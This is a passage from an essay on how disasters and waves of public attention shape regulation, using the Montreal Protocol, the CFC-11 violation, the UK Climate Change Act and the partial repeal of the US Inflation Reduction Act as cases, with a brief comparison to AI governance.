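Even a law based on the right lesson may not change what officials do. Disaster researchers in the United States had long recommended reducing damage in advance through measures such as better building codes and limits on building in floodplains. A 1988 law set up federal grants for this work, but only after a disaster had occurred. Up to mid-1996, the grants came to less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief. A law in 2000 provided some money in advance, but budget cuts soon reduced it. Birkland concluded in *Lessons of Disaster* that officials' behaviour had not changed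 because handing out relief still brought them more political benefit, as Healy and Malhotra's findings on elections would suggest.

### Why action reduces the demand for more

A weak law may also use up the public pressure that could have produced a better one. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Wlezien had already studied the gap that later became part of his model of salience:

demand for more policy = preferred level − current level

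When a government does more, the current level of policy rises and public demand for more falls, even if people want what they wanted before. A thermostat likewise turns off the heating once the room is warm. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on spending. When the government raised the defence budget, for example, public support for further increases fell.

A made-up example shows how this could go wrong with safety rules. On a ten-point scale, people want a protection level of 8 and have 3, so demand is 5. A disaster raises the level they want to 9, and demand rises to 6. The legislature then passes a modest law that raises real protection to 4, but its sponsors present it as a solution and people believe protection is now at 8. Demand falls to 1, well below its level before the disaster, although the real gap is back at 5.

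This example goes further than Wlezien's evidence, which concerned real changes in spending. But it is plausible for safety rules, because voters can seldom check whether a rule works until something goes wrong. Birkland's *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) describes how officials can give a false impression of progress through "lessons learned" reports. It argues that these reports are often written to prove that someone in authority has done something, and have little to do with the disaster's real causes.

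In the thermostatic model, public demand for regulation should also rise again when a government weakens a rule. That protects a law only if people notice the change, and they are more likely to hear about a vote to repeal it than about a cut to the inspectors' travel budget.

### Does fear make bad law?

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) that public alarm can also produce laws that are too strong or that address the wrong problem. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Each retelling of a frightening story makes it easier to recall, and some people who doubt it keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. A belief can spread this way even if hardly anyone has checked it.

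Kuran and Sunstein called this process an availability cascade. They called people who deliberately start one "availability entrepreneurs", a description that would fit Kefauver. One of their main cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old chemical dump. Alarm about it helped bring about the expensive Superfund clean-up law of 1980, although they considered the evidence of harm to residents weak. They wanted expert bodies to compare risks and give regulators some protection from sudden public demands.

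Fear has spread to the wrong target in other cases too. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that increased concern about various technologies, includes mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Neither event had much to do with genetically modified crops, but opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and national bans followed. The timing does not prove that these events caused the change.

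In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland argues that the September 11 attacks revealed little wrong with American emergency management. Congress nevertheless moved the federal disaster agency into the new Department of Homeland Security, where, in his view, the emphasis on terrorism significantly weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters. The agency had begun to decline before the attacks, so the reorganisation does not explain all of its later failures.

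Critics make a similar complaint about financial laws passed after a crash, and about the 1962 drug law itself. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls that law "crisis-driven regulatory panic". One of the paper's objections is that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most widely used laboratory animals, so the animal tests the law encouraged could have missed the danger.

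Tantibanchachai reports that FDA approvals of new single drug entities also fell, from an average of 46.2 a year before the law to 15.7 a year in the decade after it. The law was partly meant to keep out ineffective drugs, and the FDA's review eventually judged about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 ineffective. But if a third of those 46.2 were ineffective, about 31 a year did work, which is still twice the later figure. The averages alone don't show whether companies were discovering fewer drugs for other reasons or the law delayed or blocked some useful ones.

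The best reply to Kuran and Sunstein is that the alternative to a law passed in alarm is often no law. Bills to strengthen drug regulation had been stalled since 1933. In 1937 an untested medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and Congress required proof of safety the next year. Kefauver's drug bill also had trouble advancing before the thalidomide story, as did oil spill legislation before the Exxon Valdez spill. Expert bodies that slow down bad laws would also slow down laws like these, and public attention might fade before they finished their work.

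Better preparation would answer part of the objection without making legislators wait. Kefauver's hearings gave companies, doctors and researchers years to criticize his ideas in public before the vote. Many of the Patriot Act's provisions were also years old, but Congress adopted them before anyone had established how the attacks succeeded. A proposal is therefore safer to pass quickly if its opponents have already had a chance to find its faults, and if it does not depend on details of the event that investigators have not yet established.

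## How did ozone depletion win a treaty before most of the harm?

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the usual example of governments acting in time on a gradual risk. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. When governments signed the treaty, nobody had proved that the chemicals it restricts were destroying ozone. American interest in the subject had already risen and faded once.

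### Two waves of attention

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap, non-toxic and don't burn. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and, above all, spray cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in a chain reaction. Scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer in 1971, and *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) cites an estimate from that year that losing 1 percent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year.

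American consumers could easily do without aerosol sprays, and they soon cut their demand by more than half. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to endanger health by affecting the ozone layer, and in 1978 the agency banned CFC propellants in non-essential sprays. European governments mostly settled for voluntary codes, and Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions.

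Attention then faded, much as Downs would have predicted. Little happened between 1980 and 1982, when members of the US delegation to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. Forecasts had become less alarming. By 1984 the National Academy of Sciences thought total ozone might even increase by 1 percent, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), which is sceptical of the case against CFCs. Richard Benedick, later the chief US negotiator, recalled that companies meanwhile kept finding new uses for CFCs in electronics, refrigeration and insulation.

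In 1983 the United States, which had already banned CFC sprays, began asking other countries to do the same. Such a ban would have cost the United States almost nothing, but European governments refused. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore covered research, cooperation and monitoring but contained no controls. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that this disappointed many people. In May 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40 percent lower each spring than in the 1960s, a loss that people called the ozone hole.

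A coalition of about 500 American companies accepted international controls in September 1986, and formal talks opened that December. On 16 September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use by 1998 and freeze the use of halons, a related group of chemicals, from 1992. The CFC target was a compromise between an American proposal for a 95 percent cut and a European proposal for a freeze. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

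### The policy lag

| Step | Date | Years since the 1974 paper |
|---|---|---|
| US rule against CFCs in most sprays | March 1978 | 3.8 |
| Montreal Protocol signed | September 1987 | 13.3 |
| Treaty in force | January 1989 | 14.6 |
| First limit on CFCs (a freeze) | July 1989 | 15.1 |
| Phase-out in rich countries | January 1996 | 21.6 |
| Phase-out in developing countries | January 2010 | 35.6 |

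The policy lag for the treaty was thus about 15 years, or 181 months. Recognition took 150 of those months, if it ended when formal talks opened in December 1986. Negotiation took nine months, and another 22 passed before the freeze began. The United States recognised the problem much earlier and adopted its first rule in under four years.

Whether the treaty was timely depends on which harm it was meant to prevent. It came too late to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, explains that chlorine there rose from a natural 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect until it passed about 2, and ozone then collapsed. He dates that level to the early 1970s. CFCs can last for a century, so even a worldwide ban in 1975 would probably have been too late.

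Ozone losses over populated regions were still small by 1987. Sunstein cites estimates that ozone loss by 2100 would have reached 50 percent without controls and 49 percent if only the United States had acted, compared with 1.2 percent under the treaty. By this measure the treaty came before nearly all of the harm, although the negotiators were lucky that the threshold ozone depletion had already crossed was over Antarctica.

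### What the ozone hole did

Benedick says that the ozone hole was not part of the case for the treaty, although it looks like a classic focusing event. During the talks most scientists considered it an anomaly, because their models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes. Proof that CFCs were responsible came only in March 1988, six months after the signing, so by his account governments acted on a theory.

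Others think the ozone hole was decisive. Sunstein quotes an earlier study of British policy by James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner, which found that the hole's discovery "dramatically transformed the politics" of the negotiations. IISD likewise says the hole spurred on the treaty.

The dates rule out part of this second view. The United States had wanted international controls since 1983, two years before anyone outside a small group of scientists knew about the hole. But these efforts had produced no binding limits, while American industry, the Senate and European governments all moved toward controls in the two years after the discovery. Negotiators could have left the hole out of their arguments even if it preoccupied the politicians who instructed them. Benedick also presented this history to a Senate committee as a lesson for climate change, and a treaty based on theory alone made a better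 precedent for acting before there is proof.

It is still hard to say how much the hole mattered before the signing, because other things changed at the same time. About 150 scientists completed a large review of the evidence in 1986, and chemical companies were making progress on substitutes. The hole's effect after the signing is clearer. The March 1988 report attributed the hole to CFCs and found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. Little more than two years later, governments had gone from agreeing to halve CFCs to agreeing to abolish them.

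### Why governments agreed

Many accounts credit the treaty to substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had called the ozone theory "purely speculative" in the 1970s, but in 1986 it backed an international freeze. CFCs were not very profitable, and a treaty would create a world market for replacements, where American companies expected to have an advantage. European officials suspected that US producers had already developed replacements in secret.

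But the substitutes were partly a result of regulation. The 1978 ban gave American companies a reason to look for alternatives and left them with less to lose from a treaty. Benedick says the 1987 targets were at first beyond the best available technology. In his account, companies met them sooner and more cheaply than expected because they knew the CFC market would shrink. For instance, AT&T and a small Florida company replaced one CFC with a circuit-board cleaner derived from citrus fruit.

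Sunstein's own explanation is that the treaty was an extraordinary bargain for the United States. He reproduces these EPA estimates, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties follow the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Only the US follows it | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

The EPA estimated that the benefits of action were about 170 times the costs with a treaty and 65 times without one. These benefits came from avoiding skin cancer deaths and cataracts up to 2165, so the totals depend heavily on how the EPA valued lives far in the future. But even if it had overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still have exceeded the costs.

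By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases, would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits, according to an estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The Senate, which had voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action on ozone in 1987, voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining a climate treaty on the terms then under discussion. The European position also reversed, and Britain, which had resisted controls on CFCs, favoured controls on greenhouse gases.

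The American government supported international controls four years before the White House's economists produced their cost-benefit study, so that analysis can't explain how the American position began. The study did help settle a 1987 fight between the EPA and the sceptical budget office. In *The Worst of Times*, a reply to Sunstein, Daniel Magraw questions both the method and the comparison, arguing that Sunstein plays down important differences between the two problems.

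In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) drew on more than 35 interviews and emphasised the role of an international network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. They supplied governments and companies with information, helped to write policy and sometimes took over decision-making channels. Haas considered their influence on the US government and DuPont the most important, because it changed the situation that other countries and companies faced.

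Without these scientists nobody would have known about the problem, but Britain shows that expertise alone was not enough to change policy. British scientists discovered the ozone hole while their government was still opposing strict controls, partly to protect Imperial Chemical Industries, a major exporter of CFCs. Benedick says that Britain even stopped funding the Antarctic research in 1985, and that an American chemical industry association paid for it instead. British policy changed after the evidence became conclusive and the company saw that it could profit from substitutes.

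The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that people understood ozone depletion because it fitted a familiar picture of deadly rays passing through a hole in a shield. Global warming had no comparable picture. The picture helps explain why public concern was so strong, and skin cancer made the danger personal. But Americans gave up spray cans a decade before anyone had heard of a hole, and most Europeans stayed fairly indifferent to the same threat.

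Low cost is the most convincing of these explanations for the agreement itself. It accounts for the difference between Washington and London, and for much of the difference between the Montreal and Kyoto protocols. Substitutes are part of this explanation because they kept the cost low. Public attention mattered most in the 1970s, when it led to a modest ban that made later action cheaper.

### How the treaty kept working

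The treaty's original 1987 terms would not have saved the ozone layer. Scientists soon calculated that merely stabilising chlorine and bromine levels would make the Antarctic loss permanent. The treaty worked because its members could keep strengthening it without needing a new public campaign each time.

The treaty requires expert panels to assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, regardless of news coverage. For the 2026 scientific assessment, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's timetable required second drafts by 31 January, a review meeting in Geneva in July and the full report by 31 December. The scientific panel's leaders also bring urgent new findings to the parties' annual meetings, according to *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) from the UN's World Meteorological Organization.

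When the evidence gets worse, the parties can tighten limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers through a procedure called adjustment:

1. A proposal goes to all parties at least six months before a meeting.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.
3. Six months after the official notice of the decision, the new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it.

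Adjustments don't need ratification, and a country can avoid one only by leaving the treaty. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties have used amendments to extend controls from 8 chemicals to more than 90, and adjustments to bring phase-out dates forward. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and don't destroy ozone but do warm the climate. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

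Trade rules gave countries a reason to join the treaty and stay in it. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, so the market open to non-members shrank each time a country joined. The rule also eased DuPont's fear that competitors would move production to countries that had not signed.

Developing countries needed a different incentive. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick that ozone was a "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The treaty gave these countries more time to comply, and in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest was left unspent from earlier years.

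### The CFC-11 emissions

A violation that came to light in 2018 tested these arrangements long after most people had stopped thinking about ozone. CFC-11 was once a common ingredient in insulating foam, and countries had reported almost no production since 2006. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, and concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

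Reporters and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found Chinese foam factories that were using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their 2008–2012 level.

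The emissions fell within about a year after scientists reported the problem. But detection took roughly six years, and the treaty's own system of national reports had missed the problem. Much of the increase was never traced to a source because few monitoring stations were close enough. The response also depended partly on publicity, since journalists and campaigners helped to find the factories.

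Monitoring is still a weak point. WMO warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At their November meeting, the parties discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

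### Recovery so far

By the Ozone Secretariat's count, the parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. If current policies continue, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

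The size of the hole in any single year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather and quotes a scientist's estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

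A gap in the original rules could slow recovery more. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that industrial emissions are holding recovery back. Together with debris from spacecraft, these emissions could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The treaty's parties can narrow the exemption, but the companies that rely on it have more reason than the public to follow the debate.

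### What AI shares with the ozone case

As with CFCs in 1974, researchers have warned of severe harm from AI before anyone can prove it will happen, and the danger could pass a threshold that nobody has located. A few companies build the most capable models, so a rule would have to bind only a few producers, as it did with CFCs. But AI has no equivalent of the spray can, a major source of the danger that people could give up almost without noticing. There is also no substitute that offers the same benefits without the risk, so restrictions could cost companies and governments far more, and each may fear falling behind a rival. Ozone scientists could detect another country's cheating by sampling the air outside its borders, whereas a dangerous model can run in a data centre and leave no trace outside. Governments could more easily copy the ozone treaty's regular expert reviews and its procedure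 for tightening limits, but they would first have to agree on something to limit.

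## Why has repeated attention to climate change produced uneven policy?

Countries agreed on a treaty to protect the ozone layer after two waves of public attention. Climate change has had about four waves since 1988, and the resulting policies differ greatly between countries. Britain passed a law in 2008 that still binds its government to long-term limits on emissions. The United States passed its largest climate law in 2022, and Congress repealed much of it less than three years later.

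### Four waves of coverage

The first wave of attention began in June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee during a severe drought that greenhouse gases were already warming the planet. That wave was small by later standards. *Investigating 40 years of climate change newspaper coverage in the U.S.* (Lee, Leiserowitz and colleagues) used language models to sort almost 6.5 million articles that four American newspapers and CNN published between 1984 and 2025. Climate coverage stayed very low until the mid-2000s. It rose to a higher average level in November 2006 and again in January 2021, but has declined since 2023. Over the whole period, 0.55 percent of articles were about climate change, compared with 22 percent about the economy.

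The Media and Climate Change Observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) counts articles, mostly in newspapers, that mention either term. Its worldwide figures start in 2004. The year with the most articles is 2021, followed by 2022, 2023, 2019, 2007 and 2009.

| Wave | What set it off | What probably ended it | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 1992 | US drought, Hansen's testimony | Gulf War, recession | UN climate panel, UN climate convention |
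| 2006 to 2009 | The film *An Inconvenient Truth*, a major UN scientific report, the Copenhagen summit | Financial crisis, failure at Copenhagen | UK Climate Change Act, US endangerment finding |
| 2019 | School strikes | COVID-19 | UK net zero target |
| 2021 to 2023 | Glasgow summit, President Biden's climate plans | Wars, the 2024 US election | US Inflation Reduction Act |

It is harder to establish why attention declined than what triggered it, because several things usually happened at once. In reportearth's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (2025), the journalist Chris Mooney points to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as reasons for the latest decline, along with a second Trump administration that gives reporters too much else to cover. He also warns that the 2021 peak may have been unusually high, since the pandemic had delayed the Glasgow summit by a year and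 reporters' interest may have built up in the meantime.

The size of a wave of attention is a poor guide to the policy it produces. The year 2015 is not among the observatory's ten busiest, yet that December governments adopted the Paris Agreement, under which nearly every country sets its own climate targets.

Climate coverage in 2025 was 14 percent lower than in 2024 and 38 percent below its 2021 peak. It fell further in 2026. In March, when the Iran war dominated the news, coverage was 38 percent below the previous March, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *The fog of war emanating from the Trump administration* (2026). The Observatory's *Windfall war profits* (2026) reports that monthly coverage had nearly returned to its 2025 level by August, but that the total for the first eight months was still 25 percent lower than a year earlier. If coverage in the remaining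 months matches 2025, the 2026 total will be about half that of 2021.

These are raw counts, so they would fall if newspapers published less of everything. Mike Schäfer, a communication researcher whom Mooney consulted, gave this as one reason not to overestimate the decline. But the share of coverage has fallen too. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) reports that 2.4 percent of American online news stories mentioned climate change in 2021, 1.3 percent in 2025 and about 1.1 percent in early 2026. Journalists may also have switched to other terms, such as "climate crisis". In Spanish newspapers, adding such terms changed the observatory's count by 11.9 percent, which is too little to explain the fall unless the switch was sudden and recent.

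Even so, the trough is higher than earlier ones. Attention in 2025 ranks tenth of 22 years, above every year from 2010 to 2018. Attention to climate change has fallen after each peak, but not to its starting level, as Downs expected of problems that have been through the cycle.

Extreme weather sometimes interrupts a lull in climate coverage. The environment took up 2.8 percent of French television and radio airtime in March 2026, the lowest share since measurement began in 2023, and a record 19 percent during a heatwave in the week of 22 June, according to Observatoire des Médias sur l'Écologie's *Bilan du premier semestre 2026* (2026). The count includes stories about the consequences of warming, such as heatwaves, so a heatwave raises it almost automatically. In the United States, by contrast, Lee and colleagues found that hurricanes had no effect on climate coverage, probably because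 few hurricane stories mention climate change.

The French heatwave also drew more attention to some ways of adapting than to others. Nearly half of the environmental segments during the second heatwave of 2026 mentioned adapting to the heat, up from 20 percent in 2023. Most of the increase concerned fans and air conditioning, while insulation and tree planting still received little coverage. Healy and Malhotra found that voters in American elections prefer relief to preparedness, and broadcasters seem to show a similar preference in what they cover.

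### What moves public concern

If neither hurricanes nor the steady rise in temperature reliably holds attention, something else must explain why Americans worry more in some years than in others. In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tested five possible causes, controlling for the state of the economy: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, statements and votes by political leaders, and campaigning by advocacy groups on both sides.

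Pollsters had asked about climate change in different ways, so the three sociologists first had to build a consistent measure. They took 14 questions from 74 surveys between January 2002 and December 2010, tracked how the answers to each question changed over time, and combined the changes into a single quarterly index of concern.

Political leaders and the economy had the largest effects on concern about climate change. According to The Journalist's Resource, the two strongest single influences were statements by congressional Democrats calling for action, which raised concern, and Republican votes in Congress, which lowered it. Media coverage also had an effect, but it mostly followed politicians' actions and the state of the economy. Scientific information had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had none.

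Nine years of quarterly data give only 36 observations, which makes it hard to separate causes that move together. Unemployment rose in 2008 and 2009 just as Republican opposition to climate legislation hardened. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger and the climate communication researcher Anthony Leiserowitz later surveyed the same Americans before and after the crash, and concluded that political cues, not economic hardship, explained the drop in concern. The finding on weather has also changed. *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (Carmichael and Brulle, 2017) used data from 2001 to 2013 and found that weather did have some influence. The finding about political leaders is more reliable because both later studies support it.

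This complicates Downs's account, in which the public loses interest because it grows bored or learns what solving the problem would cost. On climate change, Americans seem to have responded largely to disagreement among politicians. A law's supporters therefore cannot count on public concern to restrain politicians who want to repeal it, because those politicians help determine how concerned people are.

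People who worry about climate change also rarely have it at the front of their minds. In Gallup's poll of July 2026, 1 percent of Americans named the environment, pollution or climate change as the country's most important problem, and the share had been no higher in any earlier month that year. The German broadcaster DW reports that about two-thirds of Americans are at least somewhat worried about climate change, but more than half come across news about it several times a year or less. This fits the pandemic research, which found that people stayed worried after their attention declined.

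### How the UK Climate Change Act works

The British law came out of the second wave, but its supporters had prepared it in advance. In 2005, before coverage surged, the campaign group Friends of the Earth began pressing for a bill with legally binding emissions cuts. David Cameron, who wanted to modernise the Conservative Party, backed the idea in opposition, and the Labour government then adopted it. The House of Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to 3 in October 2008, six weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the bill might have failed if it had been delayed by a year.

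The Act set a target for 2050, originally an 80 percent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels. Parliament raised this to net zero in 2019, which means that the country must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. Because no minister in 2008 expected to be in office in 2050, the Act divides the distance into five-year limits called carbon budgets:

1. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, advises on the size of each budget.
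2. Ministers propose a budget and Parliament votes on it, about twelve years before the period starts. If ministers depart from the committee's advice, they must publish their reasons.
3. Ministers must then publish policies for meeting the budget.
4. The committee reports to Parliament on progress by 30 June each year, and the government must respond by 15 October.

The budget for 2023 to 2027, for example, is 1,950 million tonnes, or an average of 390 million a year. If the country emits 410 million tonnes in the first year, it has to make up the extra 20 million in the other four. Because budgets are set years ahead, the ministers who set one usually won't have to meet it, which makes an ambitious budget easier to agree. The yearly report gives journalists and opposition politicians a fixed occasion to ask about progress, whether or not climate change is in the news.

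The committee cannot order anyone to act, and a government that misses a carbon budget faces no fine, but courts can intervene. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government had not adequately explained how its net zero strategy would meet the budgets, and in 2024 it found the replacement plan unlawful too. Each time the government had to produce a new plan.

### Did the Act change anything?

An early test came in 2011, when coverage had fallen well below its 2009 level. The Treasury and the business department resisted the carbon budget that the committee had recommended for 2023 to 2027. Cameron, by then prime minister, sided with the energy department. The cabinet adopted the recommended figure but promised to review it in 2014, and the review left it unchanged. Without a statutory deadline, ministers could have postponed the argument until the economy recovered.

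Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan studied the Act's influence in two papers published in 2021. For the first, they interviewed people from government, Parliament, business and campaign groups. Interviewees credited the Act with making climate policy more predictable and helping to keep the main parties in broad agreement, but said it had not stopped governments from falling behind on actual policies. For the second, they examined how MPs referred to the committee in debates. Speakers from all the main parties drew on its analysis, often to argue for stronger action.

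It is hard to tell how much Britain's Climate Change Act has achieved. Many of the people best placed to judge the Act also work with it, so they may overrate it. A politician who quotes the Climate Change Committee might have made the same argument anyway. Britain met its first three carbon budgets, and by 2024 its emissions were about half their 1990 level. But part of that fall came before the Act, as power companies replaced coal with gas, and the 2008 recession made the first budget easier to meet. Later cuts came mostly from electricity, where a carbon tax drove out coal and subsidies paid for offshore wind.

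Governments also weakened policies while the Act was in force. In 2015 ministers cancelled a plan to make all new homes zero-carbon, and for the next nine years planning rules blocked nearly all new onshore wind farms in England. The Act required a plan for total emissions but let ministers drop almost any part of that plan. Its clearest achievement is that it kept the government setting emissions limits and answering for them, even in years when few newspapers covered the issue.

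### The repeal pledge

In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. She argued that its targets raised energy costs and forced ministers to put cutting emissions ahead of cheap power. Theresa May, the former Conservative prime minister whose government had adopted net zero, called the pledge a catastrophic mistake, and the main business lobby also objected. Reform UK, a right-wing party that had overtaken the Conservatives in the polls, already opposed net zero.

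The Act is an ordinary law, so any government with a majority in Parliament could repeal it. The near-unanimous vote of 2008 protected it for 17 years because neither main party had a reason to attack a law it had supported. That protection weakened when the Conservatives began losing voters to a rival that had never supported the Act.

Political conflict explains the threat to the Act better than public forgetfulness does. British climate coverage fell after 2021, and more steeply than in the United States. But James Painter, an expert on climate journalism at Oxford, told Mooney that much of the recent coverage was about the contested net zero policy, sometimes in articles that did not mention climate change and so were not counted. The Act survived a decade of low attention from 2010 and came under threat when its opponents made it a political issue. A rule designed to last through periods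 of low attention may have no protection against active opposition.

### The American laws

American supporters of climate legislation failed to pass a law during the second wave of attention. The House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions in June 2009, but Senate leaders abandoned it in July 2010, after the financial crisis and the disappointing Copenhagen summit. The wave did produce the endangerment finding, a formal decision by the EPA in December 2009 that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Under the Clean Air Act, that decision obliged the agency to limit emissions from cars and supported its later rules for power plants.

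Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, after the fourth wave. It offered roughly $370 billion for energy and climate over ten years, mostly as tax credits for companies that built clean power plants or factories and for people who bought electric cars. Democrats used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. No Republican in either chamber voted for the bill.

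The Inflation Reduction Act's designers hoped that its clean-energy tax credits would protect it from repeal. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way a law creates groups with a stake in keeping or removing it. Companies announced battery and solar factories across the country, and most of the investment went to districts that Republicans represented. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leadership not to repeal the credits hastily, because companies in their districts had already started building.

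In July 2025 Republicans repealed much of the law anyway, using the same budget procedure and another tie-breaking vote in the Senate. Only two House Republicans voted against the bill. It ended the credits for electric cars that September and for home solar panels at the end of the year, and gave new wind and solar farms a short deadline to qualify. Congress kept credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, grid batteries and carbon capture, and some support for factories, though with new restrictions. Inside Climate News' *The Planet Is Overheating, But You Might Not Know It* describes the law as mostly repealed. That description fits the law's support for wind, solar and electric cars but overstates the cuts to the rest.

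The EPA then revoked the endangerment finding in February 2026, along with the greenhouse gas limits for cars that depended on it. Health and environmental groups challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington within days. If the courts accept the agency's argument that the Clean Air Act does not authorize such limits, a future president could not restore them without a new law from Congress.

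### Do local benefits protect a law?

The partial repeal weakens but doesn't refute the idea that spending money in opponents' districts protects a law. The credits that survived mostly had support from established industries and both parties. Local benefits may therefore have saved some parts of the law but not been enough to save others.

Part of the problem was that the repeal belonged to a much larger bill that also extended tax cuts, so a Republican who wanted to save a battery factory would have had to oppose the president's main priority. The law was also less than three years old. Many of the factories had not opened, and their future workers were unlikely to campaign for the tax credits before being hired. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward direct payments may also be relevant, since most of the money went to companies.

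Comparing the two countries suggests that initial support from both parties protects a law better than local benefits do. The British Act paid hardly anyone and went 17 years without a serious threat of repeal, while the American one paid out billions and lost much of its content within 35 months. Two cases can't settle the matter, especially as the British law was also cheaper at first. Support from both parties and local benefits may also conflict, because Democrats would have had to give up much of their bill to win Republican votes in 2022, if they could have won any.

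### Failure or slow ratchet?

One reading of this history is that attention cycles have failed. After almost four decades of periodic alarm, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is at its highest level in millions of years. Legal Planet's *Good News from Turkmenistan! Bad News from the UN* (2026) discusses a UN report which concludes that warming will soon pass 1.5°C, the more ambitious limit in the Paris Agreement. The United States, which has the largest historical emissions, has also undone much of what its last wave of attention achieved.

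The other reading is that each cycle strengthened policy, and the gains lasted after attention faded. The first wave produced the scientific panel and the convention on which later agreements are based. The second produced the British Act, and the third raised its target. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from the 3 to 3.5°C projected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Cheaper solar panels explain some of that improvement, but government subsidies helped bring their price down.

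The second reading fits Britain and international agreements fairly well, but not American federal policy, which fell back considerably in 2025 and 2026. Even where policy gains lasted, they came too slowly. Hansen's testimony came 20 years before Britain's Climate Change Act and 34 years before the Inflation Reduction Act, while the ozone treaty's first limits took effect 15 years after the first warning.

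Delay is especially harmful with climate change because carbon dioxide accumulates. Suppose a country emits 40 units a year and can safely emit 600 more in total. If it starts cutting now, it can fall steadily to zero over 30 years, because 40 × 30 ÷ 2 = 600. If it waits ten years, it will have emitted 400 units and have 200 left, so it will have to reach zero in ten years, because 40 × 10 ÷ 2 = 200. The delay triples the necessary speed of the cuts, and faster cuts are likely to meet more of the opposition that caused the delay.

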